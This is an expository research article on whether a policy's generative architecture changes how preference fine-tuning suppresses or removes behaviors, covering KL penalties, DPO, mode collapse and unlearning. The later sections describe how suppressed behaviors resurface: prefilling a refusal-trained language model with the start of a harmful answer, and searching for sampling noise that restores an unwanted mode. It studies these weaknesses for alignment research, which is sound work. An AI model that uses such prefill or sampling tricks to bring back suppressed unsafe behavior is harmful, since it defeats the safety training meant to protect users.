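# Does the generative architecture of a policy change how alignment training generalizes?

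## Policies, modes and preference fine-tuning

In machine learning, a policy is a model that maps an input to a probability distribution over outputs. The input may be a prompt or a camera image, and the output may be text, a picture or a robot's movements. Developers usually train a policy first on examples of a wide range of behavior, then use alignment training to make the outputs people prefer more likely.

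Suppose a wheeled robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and its policy has learned both routes from training data that contain them equally often. Its owners prefer the left, perhaps because people walk on the right, so they fine-tune the policy on pairs of routes in which the left one is labeled as better. Afterwards the robot goes left almost every time. It is unclear whether the right-hand route is gone or only rare, and how fine-tuning affected the robot's other behavior. The answers may depend on how the policy generates movements.

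A policy's generative architecture is the way it produces its output. An autoregressive policy produces its output one piece at a time, a diffusion policy starts from random noise and removes it over several steps, and a flow-based policy moves a random starting point along a learned path to an output. The generative architecture is distinct from the network type. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained autoregressive and diffusion language models on the same transformer, the network design behind most current language models, changing only which positions the network could attend to and which tokens it had to predict. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) built diffusion policies for robots on both convolutional networks and transformers. The same generative architecture can also produce different kinds of output.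 For example, *LLaDA-VLA* (2025) adapts a text diffusion method to generate robot actions.

### How each architecture draws a sample

The simplest policy draws nothing at all. A regression policy outputs a single action for each observation, and training minimizes the average squared distance to the demonstrated actions,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\pi_\theta(o)-a\|^2,$$

where $o$ is the observation, $a$ the demonstrated action and $\pi_\theta$ the network. Write −1 for steering left and +1 for steering right. If half the demonstrations go each way, an output of 0 has an average squared error of 1, while either −1 or +1 has an error of 2. The best regression policy therefore drives straight at the obstacle. Machado and Antonelo (2026), in *Diffusion-2BC*, describe this averaging in simulated driving and add that a real network may instead settle on one of the routes. Their own regression policy failed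 to represent conflicting turns at the same intersection, which a diffusion policy could do with one model.

An autoregressive policy avoids the average by cutting the output into tokens, which are words or word pieces in a text and could be short steering commands for the robot. The probability of a whole output is a product of conditional probabilities:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_L)=\prod_{j=1}^{L}p(x_j\mid x_1,\dots,x_{j-1}).$$

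To draw a sample, the program picks the first token at random according to its probability, feeds it back in, picks the second, and so on. The robot's first steering command might be "left" or "right" with probability one half each. If it is "left", the next is almost certainly "left" too, because hardly any paths in the demonstrations start left and end right. The side is settled early, and ordinary sampling never goes back to change a token. Multiplying the conditional probabilities gives the exact probability of any complete output, which matters for the training loss below.

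Diffusion works on the whole output at once. During training, the program adds random noise to a demonstrated action and the network learns to predict the noise. To draw a sample, the policy starts from pure Gaussian noise $A^K$ and applies the network $K$ times. In the form that Chi and colleagues use for robots, one denoising step is

$$A^{k-1}=\alpha\left(A^{k}-\gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O,A^{k},k)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)\right).$$

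Here $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the predicted noise given the observation $O$, and $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ are constants fixed for each step. The last term adds a little fresh noise. Chi and colleagues attribute the variety of a diffusion policy's actions to the random start, which helps determine the basin in which the action ends up, and to the fresh noise, which can still move the action from one basin to another. In their example, which is similar to the robot at the obstacle, a simulated arm has to push a T-shaped block and can go around it on either side. They report that the policy approached from the left and right about equally often and kept to one side within each run.

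A flow-based policy removes the fresh noise. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, give the version common in robotics. Training draws a noise vector $z$ and a demonstrated action $a$, takes a point between them, $I_t=ta+(1-t)z$ with $t$ between 0 and 1, and teaches the network $b_t$ to predict the direction $a-z$ from that point. To draw a sample, the program solves a differential equation from the noise to the action:

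$$\frac{d}{dt}a_t=b_t(a_t\mid o),\qquad a_0=z.$$

In practice it takes a few short straight steps (Euler's method), nine in most of Pan and colleagues' experiments. The action is a fixed function of the noise input $z$ and the observation $o$, so the same noise and observation always yield the same action.

In the two-route case, with equal numbers of demonstrations at −1 and +1 and a perfectly trained network, every negative noise input $z$ flows to −1 and every positive $z$ to +1. At $t=0$, however, the point is pure noise and carries no information about the side, so the best prediction points at the average of the two routes. A policy that took only one full step would therefore land on 0, as the regression policy does. With two steps, a policy starting at −1 already ends at about −0.76, clearly on the left.

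*Value Flows* (2025) calls flow and diffusion models cousins and attributes the simpler training objectives and faster sampling of flow models to their deterministic equation. *Diffusion Models* (2025), a mathematical introduction, derives a deterministic flow that has the same distribution at every noise level as the random diffusion process. One can therefore sample the same trained diffusion model with or without fresh noise at each step. If an experiment finds a difference between a diffusion policy and a flow-based policy, that difference may come from the sampler and have little to do with what the network learned.

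A word cannot be slightly blurred with Gaussian noise, so masked diffusion language models hide tokens instead. Nie, Zhu and colleagues trained the best-known example, the eight-billion-parameter LLaDA, from scratch (*Large Language Diffusion Models*, 2025). Training hides each token with probability $t$, drawn anew for every text, and the network learns to predict the hidden tokens from the words on both sides. Sampling starts from a fully masked response. In a step from noise level $t$ to a lower level $s$, the network predicts every masked token at once, and the program then masks a fraction $s/t$ of the predictions again. For a ten-token answer in five equal steps, the first step fills all ten positions and then masks about eight of them again.

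The user chooses which predictions to hide. In principle the choice should be random, but Nie and colleagues also hide the tokens with the lowest confidence, or split the response into blocks and complete them from left to right. The block method moves the model partway back toward autoregressive generation, so two experiments on "a masked diffusion model" may test rather different procedures. If the robot's path is written in tokens, the model could fill in the middle first, say a position to the left of the obstacle, and then a beginning and end that fit it. The exact probability of an output is no longer a simple product, and the training loss only bounds it.

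### What counts as a mode

The left route and the right route are modes. A mode is a distinct behavior that a policy shows for a given input with more than negligible probability, and a policy with several modes for the same input is multimodal. This definition is looser than the one in statistics, where a mode is a local maximum of the probability density. Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* that the statistical definition is of little practical use for diffusion and flow policies, because they do not supply their density in closed form. Under the looser definition, deciding which behaviors are distinct takes some judgment. Few people would call passing at 30 centimeters and passing at 40 two modes, although someone who tests the robot in a narrow corridor might.

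It also matters whether a policy's variety lies in its actions or its trajectories, because a policy may offer several actions for one observation without offering several whole trajectories. For example, a robot arm with spare joints can bend its elbow in different ways while its hand follows almost the same path. Longhini and colleagues use this case to show that different actions can lead to the same outcome. They formalize the point with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Because the noise input affects the robot's next state only through the action, its mutual information with the next state cannot exceed its mutual information with the action.

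Actions that are each good on their own can also fail to form a coherent trajectory. If the robot drew a new steering command independently ten times a second, it might swerve back and forth and hit the obstacle, even if the policy had two good modes at every instant. Chi and colleagues reduce this risk by letting the policy produce a sequence of actions, of which the robot carries out several before it draws again. They also separate short-horizon variety, meaning different ways to reach the same immediate goal, from long-horizon variety, meaning different orders of sub-goals, such as which of two blocks to push first. Counting modes at a single observation can miss the long-horizon kind. Researchers disagree about whether the robot policies now in use have several modes at all, and Pan and colleagues doubt that they do on the common benchmarks.

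### Preference fine-tuning

Preference fine-tuning means further training that makes preferred outputs likelier. In the classic recipe for language models, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out at length, people compare pairs of outputs, a second network learns from the comparisons to assign each output a score (the reward), and reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy toward high scores. An unrestrained policy would chase whatever the reward network happens to overrate, so the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the policy before fine-tuning:

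$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the output and $r$ the reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write that one purpose of the penalty is to prevent mode collapse, the loss of all but one or a few modes. They also use the known solution to this optimization problem, in which the best policy is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the left route earns a reward of 1 and the right route 0, and the reference policy takes each route half the time. With $\beta=0.5$, the best policy goes right 12% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$,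 it goes right about once in 22,000 runs. For any positive $\beta$, the best policy still has a nonzero probability of going right.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same target without a separate reward network. Rafailov and colleagues turn the solution around to express the reward through the policy's own probabilities, and they put that expression into a standard model of how people choose between two options. The result is a loss that needs only the pairs:

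$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(s_w-s_l)\big)\big],\qquad s_i=\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x).$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred output, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The shifts $s_w$ and $s_l$ measure how far training has raised or lowered the probability of each output relative to the reference policy. The gradient raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one, with most weight on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Every term is easy to compute for an autoregressive model, because $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is a sum over tokens. Diffusion and flow-based policies have no such sum, so they need a substitute.

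At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, and the loss for the pair "left over right" is $\log 2$, about 0.69. With $\beta=0.1$, a policy that has moved from an even split to 90% left and 10% right has a loss of 0.59. A policy that goes left 40% of the time and right 1% of the time has a lower loss, 0.53, although it goes left less often than before training and in the other 59% of runs it does something that no pair contained, such as stopping dead or scraping the obstacle. The loss depends only on the gap between the two outputs, so training on two modes can change a third. Lambert calls this preference displacement. He writes that in practice the probabilities of both outputs often fall, the rejected one further, and that researchers have proposed that the lost probability goes to behaviors outside the data. He adds that the exact impact is not well understood.

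### Suppressed and removed behaviors

If the trained robot passes on the right once in 22,000 runs, an observer will probably never see it happen, but can't conclude from this that the network has lost the ability. A behavior is suppressed if training made it rare but the network can still produce it, and removed if the network no longer can. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) proposes a strict standard for removal, under which the model should do no better on the behavior than a model that never trained on any instance of it. The comparison model might still have some success, since a robot that has only ever passed on the left might generalize to passing on the right. Such a comparison model rarely exists for large systems, and *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, treats suppression as the practical goal because full and irreversible removal is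 hard to guarantee.

Researchers therefore look for traces inside the network. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) built a network small enough to follow completely, which compresses 16 features into four numbers and reconstructs them. They trained it to stop reporting one feature. Its output for that feature then predicted whether the feature was present about as well as chance, scoring 0.505 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they reset a single number in the output layer to its old value, the score rose to 0.815. The network still held the information, but below the threshold at which the output responds. In these runs, the early part of the network was frozen. When they let it train at the same rate as the rest, the same reset brought the score only to 0.501. An output can therefore go silent whether or not this reset can recover the information,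 and which happens may depend on how much of the network the training can change.

In larger networks, the evidence leans toward suppression. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied 12 unlearning methods to image classifiers and then put internal features of the original model back into the edited one. For most methods, recognition of the "forgotten" class returned, often rising from 0% to above 80%. The test favors a finding of suppression, because it amplifies the difference between the original and edited features tenfold and so supplies much of the answer from outside the edited model. It doesn't always restore recognition, though, which stayed at 0% for a method that resets whole layers.

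The early case study of preference fine-tuning, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), examined a language model that DPO had trained to avoid toxic text. It found that the internal vectors behind such text were still present and easy to reactivate. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) studied four models and judged that one part of the explanation, that DPO works by dampening a few toxic neurons, is incomplete. All of these models are autoregressive.

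A suppressed behavior can resurface under four kinds of change. The input may be unfamiliar, as when the robot has learned to keep left of traffic cones and now meets a fallen tree at dusk. The sampling may change, for instance through a higher temperature (a setting that evens out token probabilities), fewer denoising steps or different input noise. Longhini and colleagues train a small controller that picks the noise for a frozen policy, and a similar controller could search for noise that still sends the robot to the right. Someone may also give the policy a partly written output, such as the first words of an answer it would normally refuse to give, or a path whose first meter already veers right. Finally, developers may train the policy further, on another task or on the unwanted behavior itself. Only further training alters the weights, so a behavior that resurfaces under any of the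 other three changes was still possible with the existing weights.

The architecture could affect how training spreads and how well suppression holds. If the preference pairs concern only whether the robot goes left or right around a cone, its other choices, such as whether to slow down or how to pass a pedestrian, might shift differently in an autoregressive policy than in a diffusion or flow-based one. Among policies that go right equally rarely after training, the right-hand route might also return more readily in one architecture than in another under the same change of conditions. Much of the difficulty in testing this is matching how rarely the policies go right. A policy that goes right once in a hundred runs and one that does so once in 22,000 would differ under almost any test, whatever their architecture, and so would two policies that learned from different data or started with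 different modes.

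## Theory of the training objective

In the standard theory, how often the robot still goes right after fine-tuning depends on how often the reference policy went right, how much less reward that route earns, and the weight $\beta$ of the KL penalty. The generative architecture makes no difference. The derivation takes a few lines. For a single input, put the reward and the penalty under one logarithm:

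$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The terms $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ do not sum to one, so divide them by their total, $Z$, and call the result $\pi^*$:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The objective then equals $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The term $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only policy that maximizes the objective. For continuous movements, an integral replaces the sum.

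Suppose the reference policy goes left 60% of the time and right 40%, and the right-hand route is worth 1 less. The best policy takes the two routes in the ratio

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{right})}{\pi^*(\text{left})}=\frac{0.4}{0.6}\,e^{-1/\beta}.$$

The robot goes right about 1.2% of the time with $\beta=0.25$ and about 0.003% of the time, or once in 33,000 runs, with $\beta=0.1$. Autoregressive, diffusion and flow-based policies would all end at these percentages if they started from the same frequencies and were trained perfectly.

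*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every mode of the reference policy keeps some probability at the optimum. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same formula, because the formula turns modest differences in reward into exponential differences in probability. At $\beta=0.001$, the second paper's example of a weak penalty, the right-hand route would have a probability below $10^{-434}$, which ordinary double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The papers disagree mostly about whether a mode too rare to observe counts as lost.

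Modes with equal reward keep their original proportions. If people did not mind which side the robot took, the split would stay at 60 to 40 for every $\beta$, so the penalty does not make an initially rare good mode more common. GX-Chen and colleagues correct this by raising the reward of the rarer good outputs. A bonus of $\beta\ln(0.6/0.4)$ for going right, about 0.04 at $\beta=0.1$, would make the robot's split even.

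The same $\beta$ can also have very different effects on two policies. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calculates the $\beta$ at which 90% of outputs pass a pass-or-fail check. This $\beta$ is 0.23 if 10% of the reference policy's outputs pass and 0.45 if 50% do. Fine-tuning two architectures with the same $\beta$ therefore doesn't match them unless their reference policies produce each mode equally often.

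The formula assumes that a policy can represent any distribution, which real networks can't. Dymetman shows a possible consequence with a toy autoregressive model that writes three tokens from a vocabulary of three and is rewarded when the first and last tokens match. The model conditions only on the previous token, so it can't use the first token when it writes the third. At $\beta=0.2$, the trained model put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At $\beta=0.1$, it put 97% on one of those three. The ideal policy would give about half of its probability to the six correct sequences that don't repeat a single token. Such a model can memorize one correct sequence more easily than it can spread probability correctly over all of them, and a small $\beta$ makes the objective depend almost entirely on correctness.

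Architecture can thus matter by limiting what a policy can represent. Dymetman acknowledges that the argument is qualitative, and the experiment includes no diffusion model. The toy model also collapsed at small $\beta$ when it could see both earlier tokens and represent the target exactly, so the collapse is partly due to the path that gradient ascent takes.

### Forward and reverse KL

The KL divergence depends on the order of its two distributions. The usual penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, averages over the outputs of the new policy and is called reverse KL. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, averages over the outputs of the reference policy. As the probability of the right-hand route falls from 1.2% to 0.003%, reverse KL rises only from 0.45 to 0.51, while forward KL rises from 1.10 to 3.49. If the route disappeared altogether, reverse KL would still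 be 0.51, but forward KL would be infinite. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on aligning diffusion models, derives this contrast term by term and shows that a missing mode adds exactly zero to reverse KL. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both quantities during reinforcement learning of language models and found that a larger $\beta$ shrank reverse KL drastically and forward KL much more slowly.

It is tempting to conclude that a forward KL penalty would save the modes. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimum for that case:

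$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)},$$

where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. For the robot, this gives 8.6% right at $\beta=0.25$ and 3.8% at $\beta=0.1$, far more than under the usual penalty. The rare mode still shrinks roughly in proportion to $\beta$, however, so a small enough $\beta$ or a large enough difference in reward collapses this policy too. GX-Chen and colleagues add that training with a forward KL penalty does not follow the gradient of a forward KL divergence, and that its target may not cover all the modes.

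Direction also matters for the KL divergence between the policy and its target. As the derivation above showed, reward maximization with the usual penalty minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, a reverse KL. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li et al., 2026) attributes the loss of variety in reinforcement learning to this direction. The paper's own derivation weakens that explanation, because it treats training on reward alone as the limit in which the target shrinks to the single best output. A policy that matched this target would have one mode whichever direction of KL was used. The paper's proposed remedy changes both the direction and the target, spreading the target's probability over a group of sampled solutions according to reward. It scores 43.9% on hard optimization problems, against 40.1% for the standard method, but this comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

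If a policy can represent $\pi^*$ and training finds it, both directions produce $\pi^*$. Otherwise, their results differ. *Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024) suggests that diffusion and flow models may reduce the difference because they are so expressive. This fits the reasoning above, but it is a passing remark in the paper, not a result.

Lambert reports that supervised fine-tuning preserves old skills less well than reinforcement learning does, even though its objective favors broad coverage. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of fixed example outputs, which minimizes a forward KL from the examples to the policy. Forward KL favors coverage of the new examples, which may have nothing to do with the old skills. If the robot also knows how to dock at its charger, training on examples of passing obstacles can move the policy far toward those examples and spoil the docking.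 Reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of outputs that the policy already produces, which tends to keep the changes local.

Lambert describes an experiment in which Chu and colleagues trained a model to navigate city streets with compass directions and tested it with "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy per step from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%. Lambert also summarizes work by Shenfeld and colleagues, who traced the whole difference in forgetting between the two methods to whether the training outputs came from the policy itself or from a fixed dataset. The origin of the samples may therefore matter more than the direction of the divergence. Comparing a diffusion policy trained on fixed preference pairs with an autoregressive policy trained on its own outputs would mix this effect with that of the architecture.

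### Collapse without a penalty

Suppose both routes earn a reward of 1, a collision earns 0, and there is no KL penalty. A robot that always goes left, one that always goes right, and one that alternates all score the same. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek et al., 2025) states a theorem that training still ends with a single answer.

Their policy chooses from a finite menu of $K$ good answers, each with reward 1, and one bad answer with reward 0. It has one adjustable number $\theta_i$ per answer, and a softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities $p_i$. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, draws an answer, observes its reward $r$ and makes the update

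$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i+\eta\,r\,(\mathbf 1[\text{answer } i \text{ came up}]-p_i),$$

with step size $\eta$. GRPO, a common algorithm for training reasoning models, draws a group of answers and scores each against the group's average reward. It skips any group in which all rewards are equal. The theorem covers both algorithms and says that, for a small enough $\eta$, the largest probability among the good answers tends to 1 with certainty as training goes on forever.

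Which of two equally good routes a policy comes to favor depends largely on chance. Suppose it takes each route 50% of the time, ignoring collisions, and $\eta=0.1$. If REINFORCE happens to sample left first, the probability of left rises to 52.5%. Sampling left again would raise its log-odds by 0.095, and sampling right would lower them by 0.105. But left is now more likely to be sampled, so the average change in log-odds is zero and the policy has no tendency to return to an even split.

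The claim that one good answer permanently dominates the others seems better supported for GRPO than for REINFORCE. Under GRPO, the average update to a good answer grows with its probability, so the most likely good answer gains on the rest. Under REINFORCE, the average update favoring one good answer over another shrinks as the bad answer's probability approaches zero. The published proof for REINFORCE also infers an upper bound on the average of a ratio from a lower bound on the average of its inverse, which is not valid in general. A policy that favors one good answer could therefore drift back toward a more even mix. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves a weaker statement that avoids this problem. In its model of path-finding on a graph, once the policy makes only correct moves, each further update leaves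 it, on average, at least as far from an even mix of those moves as it was before.

Dang and colleagues show that if REINFORCE with a KL penalty converges, the good answers keep their initial proportions relative to one another, which matches the formula for $\pi^*$. Wang and colleagues find that training can converge to a distribution of that form, but can also converge to one where some option has zero probability, because the gradient for an option shrinks along with its probability. The guarantee that no mode disappears therefore applies only at the optimum, which training may not reach.

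*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the penalty only counteracts a pressure created by maximizing expected reward, and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability. Like the theorems, this remedy concerns the objective and could apply to any architecture. The menu of answers with one free number each contains no generation process, and in a real network, changing one answer's probability also shifts the others.

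### How each architecture supplies the gradient

A policy can only approach $\pi^*$ through updates to its weights, and here the architectures differ. Policy-gradient methods estimate the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where the advantage $A$ measures how much better an output was than expected. The KL penalty and the DPO loss contain $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ as well.

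Autoregressive policies give exact log-probabilities, so the DPO loss needs no approximation. Lambert's example code estimates the KL penalty from a single sample by subtracting the reference policy's log-probability of a finished text from the new policy's. Reinforcement learning is still approximate because it averages over a limited number of outputs, which hurts rare modes most. If the robot goes right 0.003% of the time, a batch of 1,000 runs has about a 3% chance of including such a run. Training then has almost no evidence to keep the route at 0.003%, so its probability can drift. Policies of any architecture have this problem when they learn from their own samples.

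**Denoising error as a substitute.** A diffusion policy can reach the same action through infinitely many sequences of noisier actions. As Yang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Diffusion Policies with Backpropagation Through Diffusion Timesteps*, explain, the action's probability is an integral over all of these sequences, which no one can compute in practice. The usual way around this in preference training is to ask how well the network removes noise from an output. The diffusion version of the DPO loss replaces each shift in log-probability, $s_w$ or $s_l$, with a reduction in error:

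$$s_i\approx c\;\mathbb E_{k,\varepsilon}\Big[\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}(y_i^k,k)\|^2-\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(y_i^k,k)\|^2\Big].$$

Here $y_i^k$ is output $i$ after the program has added noise $\varepsilon$ at level $k$, and $c$ is a positive constant. If the trained network denoises left-hand routes better than the reference network does, the loss treats them as having become more likely. For a flow-based policy, the loss uses the error in the predicted direction instead of the error in the predicted noise. *π_RL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mentions flow policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method that uses the flow-matching loss in a similar way.

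The substitution relies on the fact that, with suitable weights for the noise levels, the denoising error gives a lower bound on the log-probability, up to a constant. However, the shift is a difference between two log-probabilities, and the difference between their lower bounds is not a bound on the shift. At the start of training, the two networks are identical, so the gaps between their log-probabilities and the lower bounds cancel. As training makes the networks differ, the estimated shift can be too large or too small, and it may even have the wrong sign.

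Training usually draws only one or a few noise levels per pair, and the resulting random error adds another bias. DPO pushes on a pair with strength $\sigma(-\beta(s_w-s_l))$. If the true value of $\beta(s_w-s_l)$ is 2, the policy already ranks the pair correctly and the strength is 0.12. If the estimate is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low, the average strength is 0.26. A noisy loss could therefore keep pushing on pairs that need no more correction and suppress the rejected mode further than the exact loss would.

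Each denoising step of a diffusion policy draws from a Gaussian distribution with a known mean and variance, so the probability of that step can be computed exactly, even though the probability of the final action cannot. Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization (DPPO), which Yang and colleagues describe, treats every denoising step as a decision in a longer sequence and gives the reward at the end. The estimated gradient of the expected reward is still right on average, but the sequence is many times longer, which makes it harder to tell which decision led to the reward. Yang and colleagues suspect that this is why DPPO, starting from random weights on two simulated walking and running tasks, learned more slowly than a standard algorithm with a simple network. Their alternative draws all the noise in advance and treats it as part of the input. The final action is then a fixed function of the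 observation and that noise, plus a little extra Gaussian noise, so its probability given that particular draw is easy to compute. However, this probability is a poor guide to how likely the policy is to take the action overall.

A KL penalty summed over the denoising steps can change the target. The penalty compares whole denoising sequences, and the starting noise is drawn from the same Gaussian before and after training, so the formula for $\pi^*$ applies separately to each starting noise. Suppose that 62.5% of starting noises lead the robot left 90% of the time and the rest lead it right 90% of the time, so that it goes left 60% of the time overall. With $\beta=0.25$, the best policy goes right 5.4% of the time instead of 1.2%. If the starting noise completely determines the side, the robot still goes right 40% of the time, however small $\beta$ is. An autoregressive policy avoids this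 effect because its penalty covers every random choice in the output.

A flow-based policy takes no random steps after its noise input, so reinforcement learning has no probabilities for the individual steps and no variation in them to learn from. There is a formula for the exact probability of an action, but Chen and colleagues note that it is inaccurate when the policy takes only a few steps. They fine-tune large flow-based robot models by making the steps random in one of two ways.

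The first method, Flow-Noise, trains a small extra network that decides how much Gaussian noise to add at each step, so the probability of the whole sequence of steps can be computed exactly. After training, the policy runs without the noise network or the added noise. It therefore differs from the policy that was rewarded during training, and its modes could occur in different proportions if the noise sometimes moved an action from one mode to another.

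The second method, Flow-SDE, replaces the deterministic equation with a random one that in theory produces the same distribution of actions. This equivalence requires infinitely small steps and a perfectly learned flow, so with a few large steps and an imperfect network, the distribution may differ somewhat. To save computation, the method adds noise at only one randomly chosen step per action, and an update uses the probability of that step alone.

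**Likelihood bounds for masked text.** A masked diffusion language model can fill in a response in many orders, and its exact probability would have to account for all of them. Training uses a lower bound that the program estimates by masking part of the response at random:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{t}\Big[\frac1t\sum_{j\ \text{masked}}\log p_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_t)\Big].$$

The masking level $t$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and $y_t$ is the partly masked response. A preference loss requires this estimate for both responses under both the trained and the reference policy. The estimates can be very noisy. At $t=0.05$, a ten-token response has no masked tokens about 60% of the time, which makes the estimate zero. When one token is masked, its log-probability is multiplied by 20. Using the same masks for both policies cancels part of the noise, but the rest passes through the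 same curved loss function as in image diffusion and biases the result in the same way.

The bound also describes a model that reveals tokens in random order, whereas the samplers of Nie and colleagues may keep the most confident predictions first or complete blocks from left to right. Preference training can therefore lower the estimated probability of a response without an equal drop in how often the sampler produces it.

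### Inputs outside the training data

The training objective specifies a target for the policy only on its training inputs, even with exact gradients and unlimited training. In Lambert's form, the objective averages the reward and the penalty over prompts from a training set, so what the policy does on any other input does not change the objective. Wang and colleagues prove a corresponding result for supervised training in their path-finding model. If the data contain no example of a given position and destination together, every probability distribution over the next move is optimal.

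A robot whose preference pairs show only traffic cones could therefore reach the optimum exactly, passing cones on the right 0.003% of the time, and still pass a fallen tree on the right 40% of the time, or never. Its behavior at the tree depends on how the weight changes learned from cones affect its behavior on other inputs. Two architectures that behave identically around cones might differ at the tree, and the formula for $\pi^*$ does not determine whether they do. The nearest thing to a general rule is an empirical finding by Shenfeld and colleagues, reported by Lambert, that the KL divergence from the original policy, measured only on the new task's inputs, closely tracked how much performance models lost on earlier tasks ($R^2=0.96$). That correlation concerns how much a model forgets and does not show which suppressed behaviors would return at the tree.

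## Theory of how each architecture holds a rare behavior

With $\beta=0.25$, the ideal robot passes cones on the right 1.2% of the time, whatever its generative architecture. In an autoregressive policy, that 1.2% lies in the probability of a few early tokens, while in a flow-based policy it is the set of noise inputs that still lead to the right. Theory for autoregressive policies implies that preference training barely changes what follows a suppressed beginning, and theory for flow-based policies that a smooth sampler cannot hold many separate modes.

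### Small gradients on late tokens

Language models trained to refuse harmful requests differ from their untrained counterparts mainly at the first few tokens of a response, according to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, attribute this to autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a model to continue whatever it has begun. A model has this property on a dataset if, for every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ and every $\epsilon>0$, there is a position $t_c$ such that

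$$p(y_{t+1}\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_t)>1-\epsilon\quad\text{for all } t>t_c.$$

The robot's steering commands behave this way: after a first "right", the next is almost certainly "right" too.

A nearly certain token gives training little to work with. The softmax function computes each token's probability $p_i$ from scores called logits. Raising a token's own logit changes its probability at the rate $p_i(1-p_i)$, and raising another token's logit changes it at the rate $-p_ip_j$. All these rates approach zero as one token's probability approaches one. Lyu and colleagues collect them in a matrix and show that the sum of its squared entries is below $2\epsilon$. If $C$ bounds how strongly the weights can move the logits, then before the first training step

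$$\|\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_t)\|<C\sqrt{2\epsilon}\quad\text{for all } t>t_c.$$

With $\epsilon=0.0002$, the factor $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ is 0.02. Lyu and colleagues conclude that both supervised fine-tuning and DPO mainly change the first tokens, even when the training data contain whole responses. Training makes the model less likely to begin a suppressed response but barely changes how it continues one. If someone supplies a beginning longer than $t_c$, the model should continue much as it did before training.

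Any finite response satisfies the definition if $t_c$ equals the length of the response, so the argument works only if $t_c$ is small and the later tokens are nearly certain. Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities in two open language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average probability rose sharply after the first positions and then leveled off near 0.5. They call this a soft version of their assumption and argue that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings can express the same thing.

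At $\epsilon=0.5$, however, the factor $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ is 1, while the quantity it bounds is at most 0.5 for any distribution over tokens. The bound is informative only when the next token has a probability above 87.5%. An average of 0.5 can still include both open choices and nearly certain tokens, such as the end of a stock phrase, and the bound is informative for the nearly certain ones.

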